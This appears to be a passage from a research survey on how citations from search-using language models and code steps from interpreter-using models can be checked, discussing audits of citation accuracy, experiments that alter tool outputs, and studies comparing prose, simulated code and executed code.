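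A search can also score well in all these methods even if the response has no citation that supports the answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) address this more directly in *Chaining the Evidence*. They split each training question into single facts, such as "X is the father of modern experimental psychology" and "Y is the father of X". A fact counts only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the answer. A response that gave only "Maximilian Wundt" would satisfy neither fact, because it doesn't say who X is.

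A correct answer receives a reward of 0.7 plus up to 0.3, depending on the share of facts it supports relative to the best attempt at the same question, while a wrong answer receives 0. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, the collection of hard-to-find facts, compared with 18.9% when trained with the plain reward. It had scored 20.5% before any reinforcement learning. The reward relies on another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether the pages support each fact.

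Such requirements are still unusual. Poudel and colleagues classified 13 representative systems released by the end of May 2026 and found that some encourage the model to use its evidence, but none requires it to either support a claim with evidence or withhold the claim.

### One claim, from query to citation

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether it was accurate that "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal". The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026, but Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. The model called the claim accurate and cited PayPal's website.

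The first problem was the model's query, which searched only paypal.com for Chriss's name together with "CEO", "PayPal" and "leadership". This favours pages that connect Chriss with the job, including old ones. Searching for PayPal's current chief executive without naming anyone would have been less likely to confirm the mistake.

The search returned 18 results. A result normally includes a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). The model answered without opening any of the pages.

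It then relied on an article that predated the change. The source looked authoritative because it was the company's own. The article presumably names Chriss as chief executive. If so, the citation has what this field calls support, meaning that the cited page contains the claim it is cited for. A reader who clicked on the link would find the error confirmed, and an audit that compared only the claim and the page would pass the citation.

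Even when a model opens the right page, it can misread it, or read it correctly but attach the citation to a sentence about something else. Dividing research among several models adds another opportunity for error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which some models write one-page research notes and another writes the report from those notes, a plan and a list of checked sources. If a note misstates a page's content, the model writing the report can copy the note accurately and still get the fact wrong.

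### Snippets and full pages

Walters and colleagues drew the PayPal question from a set of 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. The set included footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. With its normal web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its responses.

They then gave Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models the same ten search results for each fact, whatever query the model wrote. The correct page was always among them, so a poor query could not cause a failure. Search raised every model's accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, for example from 51.0% to 93.1% for gpt-oss-120b. On direct questions, the models gave the correct current answer in 86% to 95% of the cases where they answered.

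The models varied far more in how much they read. The share of responses for which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. The cited page contradicted 6.4% of snippet-only answers and 2.3% of answers that cited an opened page. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, skipped pages most often and was also the least accurate on direct questions, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models.

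A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading the page matters. Walters and colleagues tested three models on 50 outdated claims about athletes who had changed clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the same page in the prompt, it accepted none. gpt-oss-20b went from accepting 11 of 47 claims to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it still accepted some outdated claims when the prompt contained the current information.

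Snippets are especially risky for this kind of question. For sports facts, a search snippet gave the new club in 72% of cases and the old club in 70%, so the model often had both and needed to work out which was current. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new wording in only 8% of cases, so the model usually had to open the page to find it.

To study the remaining errors, the researchers measured how strongly the models' internal calculations favoured each club. The prompt listed the old club as a fact and also included the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B failed, its calculations favoured the new club in some earlier layers of the network but the old one in the last layers, so the page had influenced the model without changing its answer. This does not establish the cause of the failure.

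Readers could still usually have caught an outdated answer by opening the cited page, unlike in the PayPal case. When the models answered direct questions with sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and only 6 of 694 current ones.

### Audits of whole answers

Walters and colleagues used short questions with known answers. Three other audits examined longer answers, each of which may contain dozens of claims and citations. These audits are *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) and *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). All three use a language model to judge whether a page supports a claim, because having people read so many pages would cost too much.

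| Audit | Sample | Judge of citations | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 9 search products, 303 questions | Language model | Correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 cases |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 questions | Language model | Researchers reviewed 50–100 judgements to calibrate it |
| Seo and colleagues | 10 models, 11,200 questions | Language model (gpt-4o-mini) | Agreement of 0.79–0.88 with humans, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance |
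| Walters and colleagues | 7 model set-ups, 225 facts | Fixed rules, then a language model that could only pass a citation, then humans | A blind recheck agreed with the first human label in 28 of 31 cases |

In the audit by Walters and colleagues, a person read every citation before it was counted as contradicting the answer. This makes its failure rates more trustworthy than those of the other three audits, but it covers a narrower task. None of the four audits includes the leading models of late 2026, so their failure rates may overstate the problems of the newest systems.

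Narayanan Venkit and colleagues broke each answer into separate statements and built two grids, with statements as rows and sources as columns. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that appear in both grids. In their worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate. One of the other three is attached to a statement that a different listed source supports, but a reader who follows the citation won't find the evidence.

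The paper's summary gives a citation accuracy of 40–80% across systems, but the detailed results include a lower figure, 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. GPT-5's deep research mode, which investigates for longer and writes a report, had the highest accuracy at 79.1%. In that mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, compared with 58.9% for GPT-5's ordinary search. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's, so these large differences are more reliable than a gap of a few points between two products.

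Longer research did not have the same effect in tests by Onweller and colleagues. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was about the same topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

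They then varied how many times two models could use their tools:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

What Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy falls by an average of 42 percentage points between 2 calls and 150, although the shares of working links and relevant pages stay above 92%. A true claim can still fail this measure, because a claim fails if the cited page doesn't mention it or if the judge is uncertain. Their software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover.

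One proposed explanation is that the models become overloaded when they have to combine many sources. That is plausible, but longer research may also lead a model to make more claims, and more difficult ones. The percentages don't show whether the total number of supported claims fell. Two models are also too few to establish a general rule, and GPT-5's deep research results show that a longer investigation can come with better citations.

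Seo and colleagues checked whether each cited source was suitable as well as whether it supported the claim. They took questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to programming, and obtained 761,495 pairs of claims and cited pages that they could evaluate. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of citations, and in most of these the source did not support the claim at all. In 27.1% of citations, the source was of an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. They judged suitability by the type of publication, so an accurate medical blog would also fail.

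Models that were good at choosing suitable sources were often worse at representing them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku misrepresented the source in only 12.3% but chose unsuitable ones in 30.1%. Models from the same company had similar profiles, and Seo and colleagues conclude that the search system behind a model largely determines which sources it cites. More reasoning could help a model represent its sources accurately. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, against 34.1% for the company's standard model, but chose unsuitable ones about as often.

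Small error rates add up when an answer has many citations. Between 71% and 96% of responses, depending on the model, had at least one citation that failed on source type, faithfulness or fit with the purpose of the question. Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and many of the missing ones were forums. This is a good argument that unsuitable sources were undercounted, but it is less clear that unfaithful citations were too, since answers may not misrepresent forums more often than other pages.

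The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research system to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and standards, so averaging their results into a single error rate makes little sense.

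A reader also can't judge the citations from the answer alone. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations misrepresented the source.

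## What can be verified in a code step and in a search step

Rerunning a program is enough to check its output, but checking a citation requires someone to read the page and judge it. The table applies the four questions from the first section to both kinds of step.

| Question | Code step | Search step |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run or resolve? | The interpreter settles this | A browser settles this, but only for the day of the check |
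| Is the output correct for what the model wrote? | Rerunning the program with the same inputs and environment settles this | No rule fixes the correct results for a query; a reader can confirm that a cited page contains certain words |
| Does it state the problem that the user asked? | A reader has to compare the program with the question | A reader has to compare the query with the question |
| Does the output justify the conclusion? | A reader has to judge the inference | A reader has to judge whether the page supports the claim and deserves trust |

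Code and search steps differ most in whether a reader can check that the output is correct for the code or query the model wrote. A reader can run a program to confirm what it prints, but cannot confirm which pages a search engine should have returned. A citation shows where a claim came from, but the cited page may still be wrong or out of date, like the one on PayPal's website.

Software can also check far more of the intermediate steps in a calculation when it is written as a program than when it is written in prose. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists variable values, execution traces and tests of single functions among the intermediate results that software can verify.

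A reader has to answer the last two questions in the table for both code steps and search steps. Code's only advantage here is that the reader is comparing the user's question with something that has one meaning.

### A question that needs both tools

How many days passed between the Apollo 11 and Apollo 17 Moon landings? A model can search for the two dates, 20 July 1969 and 11 December 1972, and then subtract them in Python:

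```python
from datetime import date

apollo_11 = date(1969, 7, 20)
apollo_17 = date(1972, 12, 11)
print((apollo_17 - apollo_11).days)
```

The program prints 1240, and anyone can rerun it to confirm, without trusting the model, that these dates are 1,240 days apart. But rerunning it provides no evidence that the landings happened on those dates. To check the dates, a reader has to open the cited pages, confirm that each one gives the date of the landing, and decide whether its publisher is likely to be right.

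Suppose the model takes 7 December 1972, the launch date, from a page about Apollo 17. Python accepts any valid date, so the program prints 1236 without an error message. The subtraction is correct, and only someone who compares the date with the page will find the mistake.

The model could add a check to the program. In *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025), the model writes its whole solution as one Python program, including `assert` statements that stop the program if a condition is false. In the Apollo example, `assert apollo_17 > apollo_11` would catch swapped dates but miss a launch date used in place of the landing date. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass weak assertions and still be wrong. An assertion that catches the launch date error would have to contain the landing date, which is the fact the model was searching for.

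Now suppose that the model finds both landing dates but counts every year as 365 days and every month as 30:

```python
print((1972 - 1969) * 365 + (12 - 7) * 30 + (11 - 20))
```

Each cited page gives the date that the model took from it, so checking the citations would not reveal the mistake, which is in the formula. A reader can find it without opening either page, for example by trying the formula on 1 January and 1 February, which it puts 30 days apart instead of 31.

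This program also prints 1236, so a grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model misread a page or used a bad formula, although the two mistakes need different corrections.

Even the correct program depends on an interpretation of the question. Apollo 11 landed at 20:17 Universal Time and Apollo 17 at 19:54, so 1,239 full 24-hour periods passed between them. Most people would count calendar days and say 1,240, but neither running the program nor reading the cited pages can show which count the user meant.

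Models often miss errors from either tool when a task requires them to retrieve a fact and then calculate with it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 54 such tasks in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The models retrieved facts either with a search engine or by asking a second language model. Average accuracy was above 98% either way when the tool outputs were correct, but fell to 26% or less when the researchers secretly altered both tools' outputs.

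### Whether the code produced the answer

A program can be correct even if the model did not use it to reach the answer. The model may have memorized the number of days, or worked it out in prose, and added the program afterwards. In the extreme case, the program is just `print(1240)`.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeSteer* that GPT-4o often wrote code that merely contained an answer instead of computing it. They built a checker that looks for loops, searches and other signs of computation and gives each program a complexity score. They use the score only as a hint, which is appropriate because a program without loops, such as the date program, can still compute its answer.

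A program can also contain code that has no effect on its answer. When Bai and colleagues' model solved the problem whose answer is 540, its code included a line defining the expression 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, but no later line used it. If the 324 in that line were changed to 999, the program would still print 540.

A simple way to test whether a code step matters is to change an input and rerun the program, which anyone who has the code can do. If we replace 11 December with 7 December, the date program's output changes from 1240 to 1236. `print(1240)` has no input to change, so it computes nothing.

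The other experiment is to change the program's output before the model receives it, say from 1240 to 1300, and let the model continue. If the model answers 1300, its answer depends on the output. If it still answers 1240, it got that answer another way. Both experiments are necessary because a model might copy its answer from the output of `print(1240)`, and then the answer would depend on the output even though the program computed nothing.

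*Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a general form of the second experiment:

*a*\* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*′ₖ, *s*\*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*\*ₙ).

Here *q* is the question, *s*′ₖ is the altered step, and the starred steps are the ones the model writes after the change. The tester compares the new answer, *a*\*, with the original. The tester should discard the original later steps, because a sentence such as "so 1,240 days passed" would reveal the old answer.

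### What happens when the output changes

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 14 models. For code, they used single arithmetic operations and multiplied or divided every number the program printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, sometimes also reversing its sign. For search, they replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.

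| | Code | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly without the tool | 85.3% | 54.7% |
| Altered output appears in the answer | 35.5% | 68.0% |
| The same, for questions the model can answer without the tool | 33.5% | 56.4% |

The last row is the most informative, because in those cases the altered output replaced an answer the model could have given by itself. But the table doesn't show that models trust search more than code, because the questions were different and a reversed sign is easier to notice than the name of a former chancellor. When the altered number kept its sign, models adopted it about half the time, even for calculations they could do alone.

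In one comparison, six models adopted the altered numbers in 40.2% of cases when the numbers came from the code tool, but in only 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user. The models' access to tools differed between these conditions, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may never have needed the program, or it may have noticed the error and recalculated. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, secretly replaced one tool result in each of 31 mathematical problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, so most answers were still correct. In one run, Sonnet received 88/5 as the value of 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3, worked out that it should be 16, and called the tool again.

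When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi required both models to review their work before submitting it, each got every altered problem right. This result may not carry over to harder problems, because these were easy enough to solve without a tool and only one call in each run returned a false value. In 11 of the 55 runs, the model repeated the same call and received the correct result. Offering a separate checking tool helped much less, partly because the models used it in only 26 of 109 runs.

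A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it relied on the tool. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a false result from code. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of these runs and included the correct value in at least 64.2%, but the models still gave the false value as their answer.

Models also sometimes ignore a correct result from a program. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The program correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its prose reasoning and gave that as its answer. A reader who reran the program would confirm a result that the model didn't use.

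Xu and colleagues tested four models on four datasets and used a language model to classify the errors. For every combination of model and dataset, at least 15% of the wrong answers followed a correct result from code. They then added a sentence telling the model to trust a program's result if it had assigned high probability to the program's tokens while writing them, and to reconsider otherwise. This raised the average score of Bai and colleagues' model on five mathematical benchmarks from 55.5% to 61.2%. Some of the model's errors had therefore come from how it used its results, and checking the code alone would not reveal them.

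Bai and colleagues' results suggest that code is sometimes unnecessary for correct answers too. In about a third of 345 correct responses, the last code snippet failed to run, so those answers presumably came from the model's prose or from earlier output.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) altered the model's own intermediate steps instead of a tool's output. In one task, a model filled in a marking scheme for a chemistry answer and then gave a score. The researchers changed entries in the scheme and checked whether the score changed to match. In another, the model predicted the output of a short Python function by writing down the value of each variable at each step. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an answer consistent with its own steps in 74% of cases. When the researchers changed a value in those steps, its answer was consistent with the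 edited steps in only 16% of cases. It probably worked out the answer from the function itself, which was still in the prompt.

When Somov and colleagues had smaller models pass the steps to a tool that computed the answer, this inconsistency nearly disappeared in most tests. This was partly by design, because the tool's result counted as the answer and the model couldn't change it. In code-integrated reasoning, the model writes the final answer itself, so it can still replace a correct 17 with 18.

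### Formal queries, changing programs and saved pages

The distinction that Bai and colleagues draw between code and search is open to several objections. One, raised earlier, is that a database query is as formal as a Python program. If someone has made a table of space missions, a model can look up the landing date in SQL:

```sql
SELECT landing_date FROM missions WHERE name = 'Apollo 17';
```

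A checker with the same table can rerun this query as reliably as it could rerun a Python program. Somov and colleagues relied on this when they changed a column or an operator in such queries and calculated how the answer should change. But if the person who made the table entered the launch date by mistake, the query will return that date every time. Python code that reads the date from a file has the same weakness.

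The objection is correct, and a better distinction is between steps that use only the inputs written in them and steps that bring in facts from elsewhere. A formal language can express both, but rerunning a step fully verifies the answer only if someone has already established the facts it uses.

Another objection is that code and search are instances of the same process. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, write a search as

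*r* = *R*(*q*, *s*),

where *q* is the query, *r* is the returned text and *s* is the state of the search index at that moment, which the model can't see. Code fits the same formula if *q* is the program and *s* is everything else that affects its output, such as the Python version, the installed libraries, the computer's clock and any data that the program downloads.

A program that subtracts the Apollo 17 date from `date.today()` prints a different number every day. A program that estimates the odds in a dice game by simulating random rolls gives a slightly different result on each run. A library update can also change a result.

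Lin and Xu call determinism "a convenience, not a necessity", which is reasonable because they want to know which problems a model can solve with a tool. A result can help the model even if the tool would never return it again. Repeatability matters more to a third party who wants to check that result.

Most mathematical code is easy to make repeatable. The model can write the date into the program, fix the seed (the number that starts a random sequence) and list the library versions. The relevant part of *s* is then short enough to publish with the answer. Live data is harder to handle because a program that downloads today's exchange rate contains a search step, and its output needs the same checks as a web page.

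People outside a search company can't save the state of its index, but they can save the pages it returns. Walters and colleagues did this for their controlled tests, which also let them compare citations with the archived text. The archive makes the search step repeatable in one sense, because every checker sees the same text that the model was given.

Most answers come without an archive, so readers depend on links that may change or disappear. Copyright makes archives harder to share, so Yang and colleagues will release the URLs of their search results but not the text.

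A checker can also test a saved program in more ways than a saved page. For example, a checker can run the date program on other dates and compare the results with a calendar. The saved page shows what the model read, but not what a better query would have found or whether a newer page contradicted it.

### The representation and the kind of question

Answering the same question in prose helps show how much of the difference comes from code itself. From 20 July 1969 to 20 July 1972 is 1,096 days, including one leap day, and from then to 11 December is another 144, which makes 1,240. A careful reader can verify all of this because the answer follows from the two dates. Python makes the check faster and leaves less room for misreading. This is a large advantage for longer calculations, such as the earlier search for 540, where nobody would check the million angles by hand.

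Putting the Apollo 17 date into Python doesn't make it easier to establish when the landing happened. Other questions are difficult to formalise at all. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" A program can list the parts and apply the rule that every one must taste good, but someone still has to decide whether the gel does. In *FLARE*, the model translates such questions into Prolog, a language for logical rules, and then simulates running the program instead of executing it, so that it can use judgement where strict execution would fail.

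Most of the difference between a typical code step and a typical search step therefore comes from the kind of question each is used to answer. Models tend to use code when the answer follows from information they already have, and search when they need a fact about the world. Bai and colleagues are right that code also has a benefit of its own. When calculation can settle a question, code states the steps precisely enough for someone else to rerun them, change them and find a mistake. But only the reasoning that the model puts into the program can be checked this way, and the program supports the final answer only if the model uses its result.

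## Whether the gain comes from writing code or from running it

When a model is given an interpreter, it writes some of its steps in a formal language and a separate program does the calculation. Either change could explain why models with interpreters score higher, and comparing prose with executed code can't show which one does. Bai and colleagues stress the formal language, but the models in their tests that write code also run it.

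Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it by adding an intermediate condition. In it, the model writes a program as usual but then has to work out for itself what the program would print.

### Prose, simulated code and executed code

Suppose a model is asked to multiply 48,713 by 9,264. In the prose condition, it isn't allowed to use code, so it works out the product in words. With simulated code, it writes `print(48713 * 9264)` and then works out the product in prose. With executed code, Python runs that same line and prints 451277232.

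The model produces the answer itself whether it reasons in prose or simulates code, so only the form of the steps differs between the two. To test executed code, the researchers ran the same program that the model had written for the simulation, so only the executor changed. In this example, writing the line of Python does not make the multiplication easier.

Tong and colleagues used 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, ranging from arithmetic and sorting to finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Every problem has one correct answer that software can check. In three separate runs, they gave each problem to six models: Mistral's Codestral and Mixtral, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

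| Condition | Form of the steps | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Ordinary language | Model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | Python | Model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | Python | Interpreter | 48.84% |

Writing code without running it made almost no difference, with a gain of 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). Running the code added another 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). All six models benefited from running it, with gains from 23.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 36.9 for Codestral, a model specialised in programming. Without execution, the effect of writing code ranged from a loss of 1.2 points for GPT-4o mini to a gain of 0.8 for Codestral. Running the code helped more on harder problems, such as those whose numbers had more digits.

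Gao and colleagues had tried an early version of the middle condition in their 2022 work on PAL. When Codex had to state the result of its own program, it solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K word problems, far below the 65.6% it solved with chain of thought. This doesn't mean that code is a worse form for reasoning. The examples in the prompt gave the answer straight after the program, so Codex had no room to work through the program step by step. Tong and colleagues let the model reason about its program in prose before answering, which makes their comparison with chain of thought much fairer. (Chain of Code, which has the model simulate only the lines that Python can't run, mixes the two executors and so can't separate their effects.)

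### Splitting the gap into two parts

A short calculation shows where the 31 points come from. Let *C* be the event that running the program gives the correct answer. Executed code is wrong exactly when *C* does not happen, so its risk, meaning its probability of a wrong answer, is

execution risk = Pr(not *C*).

A model that simulates the program can go wrong even if the program is right. Let *e*_C be the probability that this happens, given that the program is right. The model can also reach the correct answer although the program does not. Let *r* be the probability of that, given that the program fails. The risk of simulation is then

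simulation risk = Pr(*C*)·*e*_C + Pr(not *C*)·(1 − *r*).

Subtracting the execution risk leaves

simulation risk − execution risk = Pr(*C*)·*e*_C − Pr(not *C*)·*r*.

Tong and colleagues found that the model got a wrong answer from a program that would have printed the right one in 33.08% of all cases (Pr(*C*)·*e*_C). The model was right and the executed program was wrong in 1.61% (Pr(not *C*)·*r*). The difference of 31.47 points is the whole gap between the two conditions.

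When run, 48.84% of the programs gave the correct answer. The model answered incorrectly for about two-thirds of these (33.08 ÷ 48.84) and correctly for only about 3% of the others. Even the 3% may be too high, because a model can ignore its program and solve the problem directly from the question.

In 33.08% of all cases, the model wrote a wrong answer beneath a program that would have printed the right one. Anyone who ran the program would have found the mistake, so the code can help a reader check the model's work even when it doesn't make the model more accurate.

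Executed code still failed on slightly more than half of the problems. Excluding outputs in an unusable format, 70.43% of these failures were programs that ran normally but printed a wrong answer, with no obvious sign of failure. The rest were runtime errors (11.55%), syntax errors (9.34%) and timeouts (8.67%).

### Whether prose carries something that code leaves out

Tong and colleagues suggest that the form of the steps makes so little difference because code and prose share a core, the part of a trace that determines the answer. In the earlier ticket problem, the core is the 40 euros, the price, the number of tickets and the operations that connect them. The rest is surface detail, such as whether a program calls the result `left` or `remaining`. A prose solution can vary its names too, as well as its word order, tone and level of detail.

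They make this precise for a simple kind of reader, one that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the trace's features. If the surface contains no information about the answer, the reader's average squared error is

error = error from the core + *v*ᵀΣ*v*.

Here *v* is the set of weights the reader gives to surface features, and Σ measures how much those features vary. Tong and colleagues assume that prose has all the surface variation of code, plus some of its own. The penalty *v*ᵀΣ*v* is then at least as large for prose, so code is never worse. An ideal reader gives surface features no weight, so it does equally well with both.

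The mathematics is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Language models are not weighted sums, and prose can contain useful material that a program omits. For example, a model solving the ticket problem might write that the answer can't exceed 40, which would help it notice a mistake. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail when code leaves out relevant information or prose adds some.

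They also tested the idea directly by having a model translate its programs into prose. They then gave the model a question with either a translated trace or one originally written in prose. If the programs had lost something important, the translated traces should have helped less. Both kinds of trace improved accuracy in a test with 1,000 samples per model, and the main text reports no significant difference between them.

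The appendix is less reassuring. It gives results for Claude Haiku 4.5 with different numbers of worked examples in the instructions for translating:

| Examples for the translator | Question only | With translated trace | With original prose trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 42.4% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 32.7% | 45.8% | 55.7% |
| 3 | 32.7% | 48.5% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| 10 (different sample) | 39.0% | 52.0% | 56.5% |

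The translated traces did worse in every row, including the two that this table omits. The shortfall generally shrank as the translator got more examples, from 13.3 points to 5.7 within the same sample, so poor translation probably explains much of it, but perhaps not all. The lack of a significant difference does not establish that two things are equal, and a shortfall in every row is a reason to doubt that code keeps everything of value in prose. This weakens the shared-core explanation but does not affect the 31-point gap, which involves no translation.

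### How far the result extends

Ten of the 40 tasks, containing 106 problems in total, have a score of zero in all three conditions. They include sorting tasks, which are among the easiest to program, so the problem may be how the questions specify their answers or how the software grades them. These problems lower all three averages and contribute nothing to the gap. Without them, executed code would score about 54%.

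More than half of the 31-point gap comes from six tasks that are NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. A well-known example of an NP-hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Accuracy on the six tasks was 16.8% with simulated code and 69.7% with executed code. The programs could use PuLP, a Python library that passes an optimisation problem to a ready-made solver. One line of such a program can start a search with thousands of steps that the model did not write and could hardly reproduce in prose. The gain on these tasks may therefore come from the library as well as from reliable execution. But libraries can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on the arithmetic tasks also rose, from 47.3% to 86.2%.

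The choice of models is a more serious limitation. None of the six was among the strongest when the paper appeared in 2026. Tong and colleagues ran smaller tests with two leading models of early 2026 and with models specialised in programming, but they did not score the same number of problems in every condition:

| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
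| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 167 of 350 (47.7%) | 167 of 350 (47.7%) | 159 of 284 (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 104 of 344 (30.2%) | 94 of 350 (26.9%) | 168 of 299 (56.2%) |

For GPT-5.4, the pattern is the same as in the main experiment, but running the code adds only 12.6 points. If the 26 unscored problems count as failures, the gain falls to 8.6 points.

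The row for Claude Opus 4.6 is inconclusive. Simulated code beats prose by more than 20 points, which seems to contradict the main result, but the score for simulated code covers only 158 problems, and these may have been easier than the rest. If every unscored problem counts as a failure, prose leads with about 50%, followed by simulated code at 33% and executed code at 31%. This count is probably too harsh, since some of the missing programs may have been correct. Grok's advantage from running code also disappears under this count, while Qwen's remains large.

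The tasks are also all algorithmic. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, found that code can help without an interpreter on another kind of question, which involves conditions and exceptions, such as the rules that decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A model first rewrote each question and its rules as code, with a variable for each important fact, an `if` statement for each condition and the original text in comments. The model then read the code and reasoned to an answer in prose.

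Code gave better results than plain text in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. On the hardest dataset, which uses the rules of invented board games, GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.8 to 50.3, but on another it fell from 63.0 to 55.0. When Puerto and colleagues turned the code back into plain sentences, GPT-3.5 lost 1.4 to 5.4 points, so part of the benefit came from the form of the code itself. They also interrupted GPT-3.5 to ask which facts were true at that point. When its final answer on the hardest dataset was correct, it still got 54% of these checks wrong with text, compared with 14% with code.

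The wording still mattered, since removing the comments lowered GPT-3.5's scores by 5 to 17 points on yes-or-no questions and board-game rules, usually more than replacing the code with irrelevant code did. The models are old, and GPT-3.5's advantage shrank when the prompt contained more worked examples. But the study shows that the result of Tong and colleagues shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because writing something as code can help a model keep track of many conditions even if it doesn't help it multiply.

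### A puzzle of adjustable length

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) found a much larger benefit from running code, and found it in stronger models. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The experiments used a puzzle that can be made arbitrarily long without making its individual steps harder.

The puzzle has a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term uses three of 12 input bits and equals 1 only if all three are 1. Each term also has a switch that turns it on or off. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. At depth *g*, the model receives the first *g* terms and 32 rows of data, and has to work out which three bits the next term uses. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess succeeds 0.45% of the time.

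In every row, the next term is on and all later ones are off, so the model can calculate the combined effect of the known terms, compare it with the output and deduce the value of the next term. Suppose two known terms are on in some row, one equal to 1 and the other to 0. By themselves they would give an output of 1. If the actual output is 0, the next term must equal 1, so all three of its bits must be 1 in that row. Enough rows like this identify the three bits.

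Each of these steps is easy, but there are many of them. About half of the known terms are on in a typical row, so at depth 127 the model has to evaluate roughly 2,000 terms across the 32 rows. A single mistake reverses the deduction for that row. A Python program for the puzzle, by contrast, needs no extra instructions as the depth grows:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def value(term, bits):
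    return int(all(bits[i] for i in term))

def fits(guess):
    for switches, bits, output in rows:
        total = value(guess, bits)
        for switch, term in zip(switches, known_terms):
            total += switch * value(term, bits)
        if total % 2 != output:
            return False
    return True

print([g for g in combinations(range(12), 3) if fits(g)])
```

Here `known_terms` and `rows` hold the data from the puzzle. The program tries all 220 combinations and prints those that are consistent with every row, almost always just one. The model still has to copy the data correctly, but it writes the method only once.

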